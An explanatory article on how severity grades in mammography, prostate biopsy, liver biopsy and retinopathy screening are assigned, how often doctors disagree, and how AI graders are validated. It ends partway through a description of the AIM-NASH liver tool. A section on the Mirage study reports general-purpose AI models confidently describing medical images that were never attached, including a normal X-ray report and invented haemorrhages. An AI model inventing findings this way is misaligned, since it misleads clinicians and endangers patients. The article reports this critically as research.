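# Diagnostic authority and the physician's role when AI grades medical severity

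## What is a severity grade, and who has assigned it until now?

A severity grade is a category on an ordered scale for how advanced, aggressive or suspicious a medical finding is. It usually guides what happens next, such as another scan in six months, a needle biopsy, an operation or no further action. Radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images, and pathologists, the doctors who examine tissue under a microscope, have assigned most of these grades in cancer and liver disease. AI systems now do parts of this work. Some propose a grade for a doctor to check, some replace one of two people who would otherwise both look at the image, and a few issue a result that no doctor sees. How much each of these changes the work depends on how it was done before, when grading relied less on a single authoritative doctor than an outsider might expect.

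Grading is the last of three judgements. Someone first has to detect a finding, which is a patch of the image or slide that differs from what should be there. Someone then names the disease, and only then can its severity be graded. With a prostate biopsy, a pathologist does all three at one microscope by spotting abnormal glands, identifying them as adenocarcinoma (cancer that starts in gland tissue) and grading the cancer. In mammography, an X-ray of the breast seldom settles what a lump is, so the radiologist mostly grades suspicion instead of naming the disease, and a pathologist names it later if there is a biopsy. A high mammographic grade therefore means that the patient probably has cancer, not that the cancer is aggressive.

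### One mammogram

In England the NHS offers women a mammogram every three years from the age of 50 up to their 71st birthday, at a clinic or a mobile unit, according to *Breast screening pathway requirements*. *Breast screening*, the NHS guidance for the people who interpret the images (updated in March 2024), describes the next steps. The mammographer takes the X-rays and notes any symptoms the woman mentions. A reader (any person or AI system that interprets an image or slide and gives a result) then views the images on a high-resolution workstation, alongside any earlier mammograms the service holds, and enters an opinion in a national database. A second reader does the same. A reader who wants to recall the woman for more tests must enter a reason. If the two readers disagree, a further step settles the result. Somebody then sorts the batch into routine recall, recall to an assessment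 clinic, and technical recall for images that need retaking. The woman should have her result within two weeks of her visit.

That result is coarse. She comes back in three years or she comes back now. American practice asks for a finer grade, and typically from one radiologist, often with software that marks suspicious spots. The radiologist writes a report in a fixed order, which the American College of Radiology's *ACR BI-RADS® v2025 Manual* (2025) gives as the reason for the examination, comparison with earlier ones, technique, breast density, findings, assessment and management recommendations. The assessment is the severity grade. It comes from BI-RADS, the Breast Imaging Reporting and Data System, and federal rules require its wording in every mammography report, though not its number, as the college explains in its *Mammography FAQ*. The current categories, from the college's *Mammography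 Lexicon Summary Form* (2025), are these:

| BI-RADS category | Likelihood of cancer | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 Incomplete | not applicable | more imaging, or comparison with earlier mammograms |
| 1 Negative | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 2 Benign | essentially 0% | routine screening |
| 3 Probably benign | above 0%, up to 2% | follow-up at six months, or continued surveillance |
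| 4A Low suspicion | above 2%, up to 10% | tissue diagnosis |
| 4B Moderate suspicion | above 10%, up to 50% | tissue diagnosis |
| 4C High suspicion | above 50%, below 95% | tissue diagnosis |
| 5 Highly suggestive of malignancy | 95% or more | tissue diagnosis |
| 6 Known cancer, proven by biopsy | not applicable | surgeon or oncologist, definitive local treatment |

The steps between grades differ greatly in how they affect the patient's care. At a 2% chance of cancer, the grade changes from 3 to 4A and the recommendation changes from waiting six months to having a biopsy. From 4A to 4C, the estimated chance can rise from 3% to 90%, but the recommendation is still a biopsy.

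### One biopsy

A urologist who suspects prostate cancer takes thin tissue cores with a needle. Laboratory staff fix the cores, slice them, stain the slices and mount them on glass. In *Effect of Anesthesia Type on Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer Detection*, a study of MRI-targeted biopsies, the laboratory labelled each core separately and pathologists who specialise in the urinary and genital organs reviewed all of them. The pathologist sends a signed report to the urologist. If the patient has cancer, he will hear more about the Gleason grade than about anything else in the report.

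Gleason grading is based on the shape and arrangement of the glands. Separate, well-formed glands are pattern 3. Glands that are fused, poorly formed or sieve-like are pattern 4. Certain solid nests of tumour cells are pattern 5, as is unequivocal comedonecrosis (a particular kind of dead tissue), even in a single spot. *Prostatic cancers*, a review of the World Health Organization's 2016 classification, lists these rules and several for difficult cases. A few poorly formed glands scattered among well-formed ones still count as pattern 3, and when crushed tissue makes it hard to choose between patterns 3 and 4, the pathologist assigns the lower one. The rules came from a 2014 meeting of the International Society of Urological Pathology. They are conventions, and a pathologist who applies them correctly is dividing a continuum where a committee of experts, with outcomes in mind, chose to divide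 it.

The Gleason score adds the most common pattern in the tumour to the second most common, as *Optical genome mapping identifies clinically relevant genomic rearrangements in prostate cancer* sets out. Pathologists no longer use patterns 1 and 2 on biopsies, because some of what the original scale put there proved to be very indolent or no cancer at all (*Grading Evolution and Contemporary Prognostic Biomarkers of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer* tells the history). So the mildest cancer on a biopsy scores 3 + 3 = 6 on a scale that runs to 10, which sounds alarming and mostly isn't. Grade groups fix this by renumbering:

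- Group 1 is 3 + 3.
- Group 2 is 3 + 4.
- Group 3 is 4 + 3.
- Group 4 is 4 + 4.
- Group 5 is any score of 9 or 10.

Groups 2 and 3 both add up to 7, but they are separate because a tumour made mostly of pattern 4 has a higher risk of coming back, as *Prostate Cancer in 2021* notes. Treatment depends on the grade as well as blood tests, imaging and the man's age and wishes. Doctors often offer men in group 1 active surveillance, meaning regular tests with treatment held back, while surgery or radiotherapy becomes a more serious option from group 2 up. The biopsy study just described uses the same threshold, counting group 2 and above as "clinically significant" cancer.

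### Livers and retinas

The other two scales measure several things at once. Non-alcoholic steatohepatitis (NASH) is fatty liver disease with inflammation and damage to liver cells. Specialists renamed it MASH in 2023, but the old name remains in the scoring system. The NASH Clinical Research Network (CRN), which the US National Institutes of Health set up to run studies, produced the scores below. The cut-offs are those given in *Wedge and needle liver biopsies show discordant histopathology in morbidly obese patients*.

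| Feature | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis (fat) | under 5% | 5–33% | 33–66% | over 66% | |
| Lobular inflammation (clusters of inflammatory cells per field at 200×) | none | under 2 | 2–4 | over 4 | |
| Ballooning (swollen liver cells) | none | few | prominent | | |
| Fibrosis (scarring) | none | around the small blood channels or the portal tracts | both | bridging | cirrhosis |

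Adding the first three rows gives an activity score from 0 to 8. The pathologist assesses fibrosis separately, from a different slide stained to show scar tissue. *Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease*, a review of such systems, describes how nine liver pathologists built the activity score. They read 32 adult biopsies twice and 18 children's biopsies once, recorded 14 kinds of lesion, and separately classified each biopsy as NASH, borderline or not NASH. A regression then identified the three lesions that best matched the diagnoses. Because the score was fitted to diagnoses the pathologists had already made, a high score was never meant to replace the diagnosis.

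In drug trials, researchers use severity scores to decide which patients can enroll and whether the drug worked. A one-point difference in a fibrosis score can determine whether a patient counts as a treatment success. The European Medicines Agency's *Qualification opinion for Artificial Intelligence-Based Measurement of Non-alcoholic Steatohepatitis Histology* (2025) covers the use of an AI tool for both enrollment and measuring outcomes.

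Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina. An international scale dates from 2003, and its designers intended it mainly for general ophthalmologists and primary care doctors, who see most people with diabetes (*Proposed international clinical diabetic retinopathy and diabetic macular edema disease severity scales*). It runs from no retinopathy through mild, moderate and severe non-proliferative disease to proliferative disease, in which abnormal new vessels grow. England has its own version, which the *NHS Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* revised in December 2025:

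- R0 (none) and R1 mean another photograph in a year.
- Lower-risk R2 (pre-proliferative) goes to closer surveillance with extra images, and higher-risk R2 to a hospital eye clinic.
- R3A (active proliferative disease) means urgent referral, while R3S (treated and stable) stays under surveillance.
- M1, a separate grade for damage at the macula, the centre of vision, means referral.

The boundaries between grades are based on measured risks. In the American trial that supplied much of the evidence, the chance of reaching proliferative disease within a year was 6.2% at one level of mild disease, 11.3% at a moderate level and 20.7% at a moderately severe one. The response to each grade is still a policy choice. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's preferred practice guideline, *Diabetic Retinopathy PPP* (2022), recommends that patients with any retinopathy see an ophthalmologist. The English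 programme would instead photograph many of the same patients again a year later.

English eye screening also splits the grading itself in an unusual way. A human grader ticks the features that are present (haemorrhages, beaded veins and so on). Software that nobody would call AI then applies fixed rules to turn those observations into the grade that decides the referral.

### When two readers disagree

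Doctors looking at the same image or slide often give different grades. Long before AI, screening programmes responded with double reading, in which two readers interpret the same examination independently. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) explain that if a programme recalls every woman whom either reader flags, it finds more cancers but also alarms more healthy women. Programmes therefore add arbitration, a step that decides which result stands. A third reader may do this alone, or the readers may discuss the case until they reach consensus, sometimes as a panel.

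The NHS makes double reading mandatory for breast screening but leaves blinding optional. Its software can hide the first reader's opinion from the second, though paperwork left in view may still reveal it. Services choose either a third reader or a panel to arbitrate, and those that recall too many women can also send cases to arbitration when both readers see an abnormality. An arbitrator who sees only flagged cases can prevent unnecessary recalls but cannot find a cancer that both readers missed. The arbitrator may also wrongly dismiss a cancer that one reader caught, a risk the NHS guidance does not discuss at length.

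The Commission's review estimated that double reading finds 497 cancers per 100,000 mammograms, against 460 with single reading. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between a negative screening and the next one due, fell from 220 to 172. The effect on false alarms is less clear. The pooled accuracy studies gave slightly fewer with double reading, while a partly overlapping set of cohort studies gave 443 more per 100,000, with a margin of error that includes no difference. The accuracy studies used film rather than digital images, and the review found no estimate of deaths prevented. The expert panel split 10 to 9, with one abstention, on whether the benefits were "small" or "moderate", and the Commission's recommendation of double reading is conditional. Better evidence for digital images comes from a retrospective analysis of 805,206 women at 33 British centres. *Double Reading with Arbitration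 Improves Cancer Detection from Mammograms*, in Diagnostic Imaging, reports that double reading with arbitration led to fewer recalls and more cancers found there than single reading.

Many of these readers are not doctors. Radiographers train to take X-rays, and some go on to interpret them. In England, two advanced radiographers may double-read a mammogram. Until about ten years ago, a medical practitioner had to arbitrate or lead the arbitration panel. In 2016, PHE Screening announced in *New breast screening guidance enables radiographers to get involved in arbitration* that radiographers with the right skills and experience could do so too. Under the current guidance, a single arbitrator should have consultant-level standing, read at least 5,000 cases a year, work in the assessment clinic and be audited regularly. It describes the necessary skills as "not necessarily related to the profession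 of the arbitrator". A woman in England can therefore have her mammogram read twice, arbitrated and cleared without a physician looking at it. In eye screening, technicians and optometrists also grade alongside ophthalmologists, as the contents of *The management of grading quality* (2015) show. *Diabetic Eye Screening pathway overviews* describes first, second and arbitration grading, after which the clinical lead or a designated senior grader reviews every image with referable disease.

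Pathologists have been less formal about settling disagreements over grades. In *Clinicopathological Analysis of the ISUP Grade Group And Other Parameters*, a study of surgically removed prostates, one of two pathologists wrote up the findings and a third reviewed the slides at a shared microscope. They discussed disagreements, and if they couldn't agree, the view of the third, who had the longest experience with prostate cancer, prevailed. Because the third pathologist came in after the first write-up, this was not double reading in the strict sense. Liver trials are stricter, and the European Medicines Agency describes the generally recommended method as two central readers with a third as arbitrator.

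### Measuring accuracy and agreement

Measuring a reader's accuracy requires a reference standard, the result that counts as correct. For a mammogram, it can be a later biopsy or the absence of cancer over the next few years. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that a reader calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that the reader calls negative. In the European figures, about 7 of 1,000 women have breast cancer. Single reading finds about 5 of them (sensitivity 0.75) and double reading about 6 (0.83). Of the 993 without cancer, single reading wrongly flags about 50 (specificity 0.95) and double reading about 40 (0.96). Both measures need a yes or no, so anyone applying them to a graded scale has to choose a cutoff, such as "BI-RADS 4 or above", and loses the distinctions between grades on the same side of it.

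Weighted kappa keeps the whole scale. It measures agreement between two readers, corrected for the agreement they would reach by chance, and counts larger disagreements more heavily:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\text{observed weighted disagreement}}{\text{weighted disagreement expected by chance}}$$

With linear weights, a disagreement counts in proportion to the number of steps between the grades. On a three-grade scale, agreement costs 0, a one-step difference 0.5 and a two-step difference 1. Suppose two pathologists grade 100 biopsies:

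| | Second reader: 1 | Second reader: 2 | Second reader: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reader: 1 | 30 | 8 | 0 | 38 |
| First reader: 2 | 7 | 25 | 5 | 37 |
| First reader: 3 | 0 | 5 | 20 | 25 |
| Total | 37 | 38 | 25 | 100 |

The two readers agree on 75 of the 100 biopsies, a raw agreement of 75%. The other 25 are all one step apart, so the observed weighted disagreement is 25 × 0.5 = 12.5 per 100. The chance figure is the weighted disagreement expected if each reader kept the same totals but assigned grades at random. The first reader uses grade 1 for 38% of biopsies and the second uses grade 2 for 38%, so that combination would occur by chance in 0.38 × 0.38, or about 14%, of cases. Adding up all the combinations gives 46.9 biopsies one step apart and 18.75 two steps apart, for a weighted disagreement of 23.4 + 18.75 = 42.2. Kappa is 1 − 12.5/42.2, or about 0.70.

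If the same 25 disagreements are instead between grades 1 and 3, split 13 and 12, raw agreement is still 75%, but weighted kappa drops to about 0.46. This sensitivity to large errors is the reason to use weighted kappa. However, kappa also varies with the mix of cases, so values from two studies are not directly comparable. Linear weights also penalize every one-step error equally, even though on BI-RADS an error between 3 and 4A changes whether the patient gets a biopsy, while one between 4A and 4B has no immediate effect.

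Trials of AI rely heavily on non-inferiority, a finding that a new method is not worse than the old one by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the old method has a sensitivity of 80% and the margin is 5 points. If the new method scores 1 point lower, with a confidence interval from 3 points lower to 1 point higher, it is non-inferior, because even the lower end of that interval is within the margin. If a smaller trial found the same 1-point difference with an interval from 7 points lower to 5 higher, it would not show non-inferiority, because the loss could exceed 5 points. The margin is a judgement about how much loss is tolerable, and a wide one makes non-inferiority easy to show. In the European Medicines Agency's case, the applicant combined this test with weighted kappa, using preset margins to compare the AI's agreement with a reference panel to individual pathologists' agreement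 with the same panel.

### The roles AI can take

AI can enter this process at several points. In order of rising authority:

1. **Sorting the worklist.** The software moves suspicious examinations to the top of the queue. Doctors still read all of them, in a different order.
2. **Marking findings.** The software outlines a spot on the image, and the doctor decides whether it is anything and how to grade it.
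3. **Proposing a grade.** AIM-NASH, the liver tool that the European agency accepted for trials, scores fat, inflammation, ballooning and fibrosis. A pathologist checks that the sample is usable, looks for anything else of note, and accepts or rejects each score.
4. **Acting as second reader.** The AI result takes the place of one human opinion in double reading.
5. **Arbitrating.** Two readers disagree and the AI result settles which of them stands.
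6. **Reporting alone.** The AI result goes out with no doctor reading the case. Specialty Vision's *Teleretinal Screening and AI in Retinal Disease Detection* counts three devices with US clearance to screen for diabetic retinopathy this way; the legal categories behind such clearances are a separate matter.

When AI sorts, marks or proposes, a doctor still gives the result for every patient. The AI is assistive if the doctor sees its output before giving the result and remains responsible for that result. The doctor keeps formal authority but may lose influence, since a doctor who nearly always accepts the proposed grade decides less than their formal role implies.

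AI gains some diagnostic authority when it acts as second reader. Under human double reading, if one radiologist called a mammogram normal, a second person had to agree before the woman got the all-clear. Now it is enough for the software to classify the mammogram as normal too. If it doesn't, the case goes to arbitration. The software can't recall the woman by itself, so it has mostly gained the power to close cases. An AI arbitrator can close a case or recall the woman, but only when two readers have disagreed. An AI that reports alone can do either for every mammogram it reads.

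A hospital can also turn AI sorting into autonomous reporting without changing the software. A program that ranks mammograms by suspicion is a scheduling aid as long as radiologists read every mammogram on the list. If the hospital lets them stop at some score and report everything below it as normal, the process becomes autonomous triage, in which AI clears some examinations without a doctor reading them and sends the rest to doctors.

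## How well do doctors agree on severity, and what is an AI grade measured against?

Whether AI should take on any of these roles depends partly on how reliable doctors' own grades are. Doctors agree well on whether disease is present but less well on how severe it is. In *Expected impact of MRI-targeted biopsy interreader variability among uropathologists*, six pathologists with 3 to 50 years of experience read the same prostate biopsies. Their kappa was 0.9 on whether a man had cancer, but 0.7 on whether it was in grade group 3 or above. In *Reliability of whole mount radical prostatectomy histopathology as the ground truth*, two pathologists marked up 74 slides from ten removed prostates to supply correct answers for imaging AI. They agreed on every slide about whether cancer was present. Kappa was 0.82 for the most common Gleason pattern, 0.73 for the second most common, and 0.36 for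 small areas of pattern 5, the most aggressive kind.

### Gleason grades

Kappas for Gleason grading vary a lot between studies, largely because the researchers chose different slides. The first four rows below come from *Low‐risk prostate lesions*, a review of the evidence on the mildest prostate cancers. The other two come from *Validation of an AI-based end-to-end model for prostate pathology* (Ji, Zelic and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI grader on Swedish biopsies from 1998 to 2015.

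| Readers | What they graded | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| 23 urological pathologists | 87 biopsies | 0.60–0.73 between pairs |
| 13 pathologists and 2 trainees | 100 biopsies, compared with a three-expert consensus | 0.82 (median) |
| 11 urological pathologists | 17 textbook examples of patterns 3 to 5 | 0.76 |
| The same 11 | 17 examples picked as hard to reproduce | 0.27 |
| 3 pathologists | 347 cores picked at random | 0.90–0.94 |
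| 3 pathologists | 548 cancerous cores on which two of them had disagreed | 0.57–0.67 |

Two of the three pathologists in the Swedish study took part in both exercises, so the drop from above 0.9 to about 0.6 comes mostly from differences between the cores. The random sample also included healthy tissue, which is easy to grade. When Ji and colleagues compared their AI with one pathologist, kappa was 0.86 over all cores and about 0.7 over the cancerous ones. They used quadratic weights, which square the number of steps between two grades and so penalize a one-step disagreement only lightly. The earlier example of 100 biopsies has a kappa of 0.70 under linear weights and 0.79 under quadratic weights.

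A kappa also doesn't show whether a doctor tends to grade higher or lower than others. In one French study in the review, ten pathologists graded the same 104 tissue images, and the share each scored 6 or below ranged from 18.5% to 68.4%. Ji and colleagues cite Dutch records of 35,258 patients, in which over half of the laboratories differed significantly from the national average, and in 71% of laboratories the pathologists differed significantly from one another in how often they assigned group 1. Doctors offer surveillance most readily for group 1, so some men's treatment presumably depends on who read the biopsy.

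Doctors also disagree with their own earlier grades. The review describes two pathologists who regraded 23 biopsies in 2000, about ten years after first grading them, without seeing their old results. They raised eight grades and lowered two. In a larger American study, one pathologist regraded 454 biopsies originally scored 6, raising 38% of the scores and lowering 5%. Random inconsistency would move grades both ways, so most of this looks like a change in where pathologists set the boundaries between grades.

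### Livers, breasts and retinas

The NASH scores show the same split between easy and hard features. *Association of Histologic Disease Activity With Progression of Nonalcoholic Fatty Liver Disease* gives kappas for the specialist committee of the network that devised the scores. *Discordant pathological diagnosis of non‐alcoholic fatty liver disease* compares hospital pathologists with two central specialists on biopsies from 150 patients. *Inter-observer and Intra-observer Agreement in Pathological Evaluation of Non-alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease* covers 96 biopsies and uses the intraclass correlation, on which 1 also means perfect agreement.

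| Feature | Specialist committee (kappa) | Hospital and central pathologists (same score) | 96 biopsies (intraclass correlation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steatosis | 0.77 | 63% | 0.65 |
| Fibrosis | 0.75 | 43% | 0.50 |
| Ballooning | 0.54 | 49% | 0.01 |
| Lobular inflammation | 0.46 | 51% | 0.29 |
| Total activity score | 0.52 | 27% | 0.62 |

The columns use different statistics, so only the order within each column is informative. Agreement is highest for fat in every column. It is low for ballooning and inflammation, with almost no agreement on ballooning in the third study. The hospital pathologists also gave consistently higher grades and diagnosed NASH in 54% of patients, compared with 34% for the central pair. The European Medicines Agency notes that these problems have persisted despite years of training, and that pathologists also agree with their own earlier scores less than they should.

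For BI-RADS, the choice of statistic can change the conclusion. In *Magnetic resonance imaging in diagnosis of indeterminate breast (BIRADS 3 & 4A)*, four radiologists assigned categories to breast MRI scans, and their kappa was 0.21. The same readings scored 0.65 on Gwet's AC1, which corrects for chance differently. A gap that wide usually means most cases fell into one category. Suppose two readers each call 90 of 100 scans benign and agree on 86. They would agree on 82 by chance, so kappa is only (86 − 82)/(100 − 82), or 0.22. Agreement on mammograms may be higher or lower than in this MRI study. Disagreement is easier to see in breast density, which BI-RADS grades separately from suspicion. One reader in *Inter-observer agreement according to three methods of evaluating mammographic density* put 40% of 384 women in the two densest categories, while the other put 28%.

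Retinopathy results vary with the scale and the setting:

- Three graders using a detailed research scale reached weighted kappas of 0.65 to 0.75 in *Comparison of montage with conventional stereoscopic seven-field photographs*.
- Physicians in *Diabetic Retinopathy Grading and Concurrent Cardiorenal Biomarker Abnormalities in Type 2 Diabetes* reached 0.88 on five grades in 401 patients.
- In *Variability of Grading DR Screening Images among Non-Trained Retina Specialists*, three graders gave the same grade to 56% of images and three different grades to 5%.
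- The 23 optometrists and ophthalmologists in *Examining the Visual Search Behaviour of Experts* matched the dataset's exact grade 65% of the time, but its refer-or-not decision 86% of the time. Moderate disease was hardest, at 37.5%.

### Why they disagree

Doctors disagree mostly on borderline cases, because the grades divide a continuum into steps. Disagreement increases as the features get finer. In *Pathologist-like explainable AI for interpretable Gleason grading in prostate cancer* (2024), groups of three pathologists labelled Gleason patterns in tissue images, and agreement within the groups (kappa) ranged from 0.23 to 1.00. For the detailed features behind each pattern, kappa was as low as −0.22 in some groups, which is worse than chance.

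Other disagreements have simpler causes. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards*, Krause, Gulshan and colleagues (2017) had a retina specialist review 193 images for which the majority grade from three ophthalmologists differed from a specialist panel's grade. In 69, the ophthalmologists had missed a microaneurysm, a pinpoint bulge in a tiny blood vessel. In another 39, the disagreement was about whether a mark was disease or an artefact such as dust on the lens. In 30, it was about whether a red dot was a microaneurysm or a haemorrhage, which can determine whether the disease is graded mild or moderate.

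A grade can be wrong even when everyone agrees on it, because a biopsy needle removes only slivers of the prostate and can miss the worst part of the tumour. A better pathologist or better software can't fix this, since both can grade only the tissue that was removed. More extensive sampling makes grades more accurate (*Grade Group accuracy is improved by extensive prostate biopsy sampling*).

### What counts as the correct grade

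Researchers can compare an AI grade with one expert's grade, with a panel's, or with what later happened to the patient.

Using one expert costs little and can cover a lot of material. A single pathologist graded all 10,366 cores in the main comparison by Ji and colleagues, which gave the study one consistent standard across 14 Swedish regions. But the AI tended to place this pathologist's group 1 cores either in group 1 or one group higher, and we can't tell from the comparison whether the AI graded too high or the pathologist too low.

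A panel corrects some of the mistakes that doctors make when grading alone. Krause and colleagues had three retina specialists grade images separately and then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus. Alone, each specialist caught between 74% and 82% of the images that the panel graded moderate or worse. A majority vote caught 88%, and the specialists identified the rest only through discussion. They also had to refine the grade definitions as they worked, and said afterwards that they had been more precise than in everyday practice.

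The type of panel also changes the AI's result. An older model scored 0.952 against the majority vote and 0.942 against the discussed consensus, on a measure where 1 means perfect separation of diseased from healthy and 0.5 means chance. An improved model scored 0.986 against both, so the improvement looked bigger against the discussed consensus, which is the better standard.

Even a good panel can't correct a mistake that all its members share, and some reference standards aren't independent of the AI. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* compared AI with the regional graders of a national screening programme. When the AI and the graders agreed on an image that nobody had adjudicated, their shared grade counted as correct, so any mistake they both made on those images counted as a success for both.

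In *Validation of Diagnostic Artificial Intelligence Models for Prostate Pathology* (Muhammad Ali, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a third pathologist re-examined nine biopsy slides from Iraqi Kurdistan on which at least two of three AI models had apparently made serious errors. After this review, four of the five errors on those slides by the model built specifically for prostate grading no longer counted as errors. This is decent evidence that the first two pathologists were sometimes wrong, but weaker evidence that the AI is accurate, because rechecking only its apparent errors can raise its score and never lower it.

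A grade can also be checked against later outcomes, which don't depend on a second opinion about the same image. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious spot on a mammogram was cancer, a cancer found between screenings (an interval cancer) may reveal a miss, and deaths show whether high grades meant dangerous disease. But women with a normal result rarely have a biopsy, so missed cancers are found late or never, and some interval cancers could not have been seen at the screening. A biopsy result is also a pathologist's judgement, more reliable on whether there is cancer than on its grade. Treatment makes deaths harder to interpret, because a man whose high grade leads to a successful operation will look, years later, like a man who was graded too high.

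Ji and colleagues checked their AI's grades against deaths from prostate cancer among 965 men. Men the AI had put in group 5 died of prostate cancer at roughly five to seven times the rate of those in group 1, depending on the exact Gleason score. Groups 1 and 2 did not clearly differ. The AI also found no cancer in the slides of 58 men diagnosed with prostate cancer, 18 of whom died of it. (This is not a death rate, because the researchers deliberately selected similar numbers of men who died and men who didn't.) The AI's grades are clearly related to survival, but the researchers had no comparable patient-level grades from pathologists, so we can't tell from this study whether the AI's grades predict survival better than a doctor's.

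### When the panel is wrong

If the panel gives 100 biopsies a yes/no grade, such as "grade group 2 or above", and gets 90 of them right, nobody knows which 90 those are.

| | Actually right | Agrees with the panel |
|---|---|---|
| A perfect AI | 100 | 90 |
| A reader whose errors are independent of the panel's | 90 | 82 |
| An AI that copies the panel's errors | 90 | 100 |

The perfect AI scores 90 because it disagrees with the panel on the ten biopsies the panel gets wrong. The reader scores 82, agreeing with the panel on 81 biopsies where both are right (0.9 × 0.9) and one where both are wrong (0.1 × 0.1), since two wrong answers to a yes/no question are the same answer. The copying AI is only as accurate as the reader, but it scores 100, which is 18 points more than the reader and ten more than the perfect AI.

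Any score above 90 against a panel like this must come partly from matching the panel's mistakes. In practice nobody knows that the ceiling is 90, so a published 95% could mean an excellent panel or an AI with the same blind spots. Doctors' errors also aren't fully independent, because a borderline slide is hard for everyone, so real doctors would probably score above 82. There is a realistic risk that the AI copies the panel's mistakes whenever the people who graded the training images, or colleagues who learned the same habits, also sit on the panel.

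### Does disagreement justify giving AI the decision?

Disagreement among pathologists proves that some of them are sometimes wrong, but not that AI is right more often, so it isn't enough reason to let software decide. Software that put every biopsy in group 2 would be perfectly consistent, but it would misgrade every biopsy that belonged in another group.

On the 548 disputed cores, the three pathologists had average kappas of 0.57, 0.64 and 0.67 with one another. The AI averaged 0.62 with all three, which is within their range. Muhammad Ali and colleagues likewise found an average kappa of 0.799 between pairs of pathologists and 0.801 between AI and pathologist. These results support using AI as one more competent reader, but not letting it overrule the pathologists.

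Consistency is still useful by itself. In a drug trial that compares biopsies before and after treatment, a steady bias does less harm than two pathologists with opposite biases. Researchers can measure and correct a steady bias, but they have no realistic way to do this for forty pathologists who are each biased differently. But an undetected error in the software repeats in every hospital that uses it.

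AI grading is also consistent only under some conditions. All the AI models graded the Iraqi slides similarly on three scanners, with kappas above 0.90. But two of three models agreed less with the pathologist as the Swedish slides got older. The European Medicines Agency accepted the liver tool for only one scanner model.

Training can also reduce disagreement. *Low‐risk prostate lesions* reports that teaching raised the share of correct Gleason grades from 70.5% to 86.6% among 85 Swedish pathologists and trainees. In Wales, 24 pathologists improved from a kappa of 0.27 to 0.40 on scores of 5 to 6, but agreement remained limited. The case for AI is stronger where training has failed, as with ballooning, provided someone has shown that the AI grade is closer to a trustworthy standard.

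### Can AI trained on doctors' grades exceed them?

An AI trained on many doctors' grades can be more accurate than the individual doctors, because their random errors cancel out. If nine doctors are each right 80% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 98% of the time. The AI can learn something like that majority view without repeating each doctor's random errors. The liver tool seems to be an example. Ten pathologists supplied its training scores, and it then matched a reference panel better than individual pathologists did on inflammation and ballooning, the two features on which doctors agree least.

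A small number of better labels can be enough. Krause and colleagues trained their retinal model on about 1.6 million images with ordinary grades and used only 3,737 images with panel grades to tune it. The resulting model matched individual specialists.

If all nine doctors misread the same kind of gland, their errors don't cancel, and a model trained on their grades will misread it too. A model trained on Gleason grades from 1990 would have learned to give a score of 6 to many tumours that pathologists later scored higher, and more data from 1990 would only have reinforced the error. Predicting a panel's grades better than individual doctors do is a real achievement, but researchers need patient outcomes to tell whether the panel set the boundaries between grades correctly.

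### General-purpose models and missing images

The systems discussed so far each do a narrow job. The Swedish prostate model assigns Gleason patterns to pieces of a scanned slide and can't discuss them. Such a model can still pick up irrelevant signals, such as how a laboratory stains its slides, but it receives no written question whose wording could hint at the answer. General-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, accept both text and images, and researchers usually test them with written questions about a picture.

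In *Mirage*, a Stanford study, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models (GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) six standard image tests, three of them medical. They then repeated the tests without the images, while still telling the models that an image was there. On average, the models kept 70% to 80% of their original accuracy, and the medical tests were among the easiest to answer without the images.

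Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 100,000 public questions from a large chest X-ray test, with the images removed. On test questions it had not seen, it outscored every leading model and beat the radiologists by more than 10% on average. It had learned how the questions were written. Because a model can get the top score without seeing an X-ray, scores on this test, including the radiologists', are weak evidence of who can read one.

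The 70% to 80% ratio makes no allowance for guessing, although one of the medical tests consists of yes/no questions, where a coin toss gets half right. The study's counts also vary more than the average suggests. On a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each, Gemini 3 Pro got 38% right without images and 78% with them, so the images helped considerably. When the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without images, accuracy on that set fell to between 39% and 52%, still well above the 20% expected from guessing. On a microscopy test it fell to between 15% and 23%, about the level expected from guessing. This filter is harsh because it removes questions that a model got right by luck and keeps those whose wording points to the wrong answer.

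In a separate experiment, the researchers asked a wider group of models 200 questions about non-existent images, without any instruction to pretend. The models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. GPT-5 wrote a normal report for a chest X-ray that nobody had attached. Gemini 2.5 Pro, asked to check a missing retinal photograph for diabetic retinopathy, described microaneurysms, haemorrhages and their positions. In a clinic, a failed upload could therefore produce a plausible grade instead of an error message.

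All these models date from 2025 and their makers have since released newer ones, so the percentages may be out of date. The tests also measured question answering, not severity grading. The flaw in the method doesn't depend on the model, though, and it is easy to remedy. Asadi and colleagues propose that anyone testing a model on medical images should repeat the test without the images and report the difference.

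## What happens when AI grades tissue samples?

AIM-NASH, which scores liver biopsies in drug trials, is one of the best-documented cases of AI grading tissue. It was built by PathAI, a Boston company, which has called it AIM-MASH AI Assist since the disease NASH was renamed MASH (PathAI, 2025). Most of the evidence comes from PathAI's own studies. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) examined these studies in its opinion, which includes several results less favorable than the main finding.

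### From slide to score

Each biopsy yields two slides, one with the standard pink and purple stain (haematoxylin and eosin) and one with a trichrome stain for scar tissue. A technician scans both at 40× magnification.

Convolutional neural networks, which learn to recognize local patterns in images, then label every pixel. One network detects flaws in the slide or scan. Others mark fat, ballooned cells, inflammation and several kinds of scar, and they separate diseased scarring from the fibrous tissue found in healthy livers. PathAI trained these networks on 116,346 annotations by 76 pathologists. Most of the slides came from NASH trials, but some came from patients with hepatitis B or a bile duct disease, so the training data also included livers damaged in other ways.

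A second model, a graph neural network, turns the labels into a grade. Fibrosis stage depends on where the scar tissue lies and whether it forms bridges, so counting scar pixels wouldn't give the right stage. The model instead represents the labelled tissue as connected points and learns which arrangements go with which scores. Ten liver pathologists scored the training slides, 1,530 for the first three features and 1,292 for fibrosis.

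Ten pathologists have ten sets of habits, and PathAI built this into the model. In simplified form:

$$s_{ip} = f(x_i) + b_p$$

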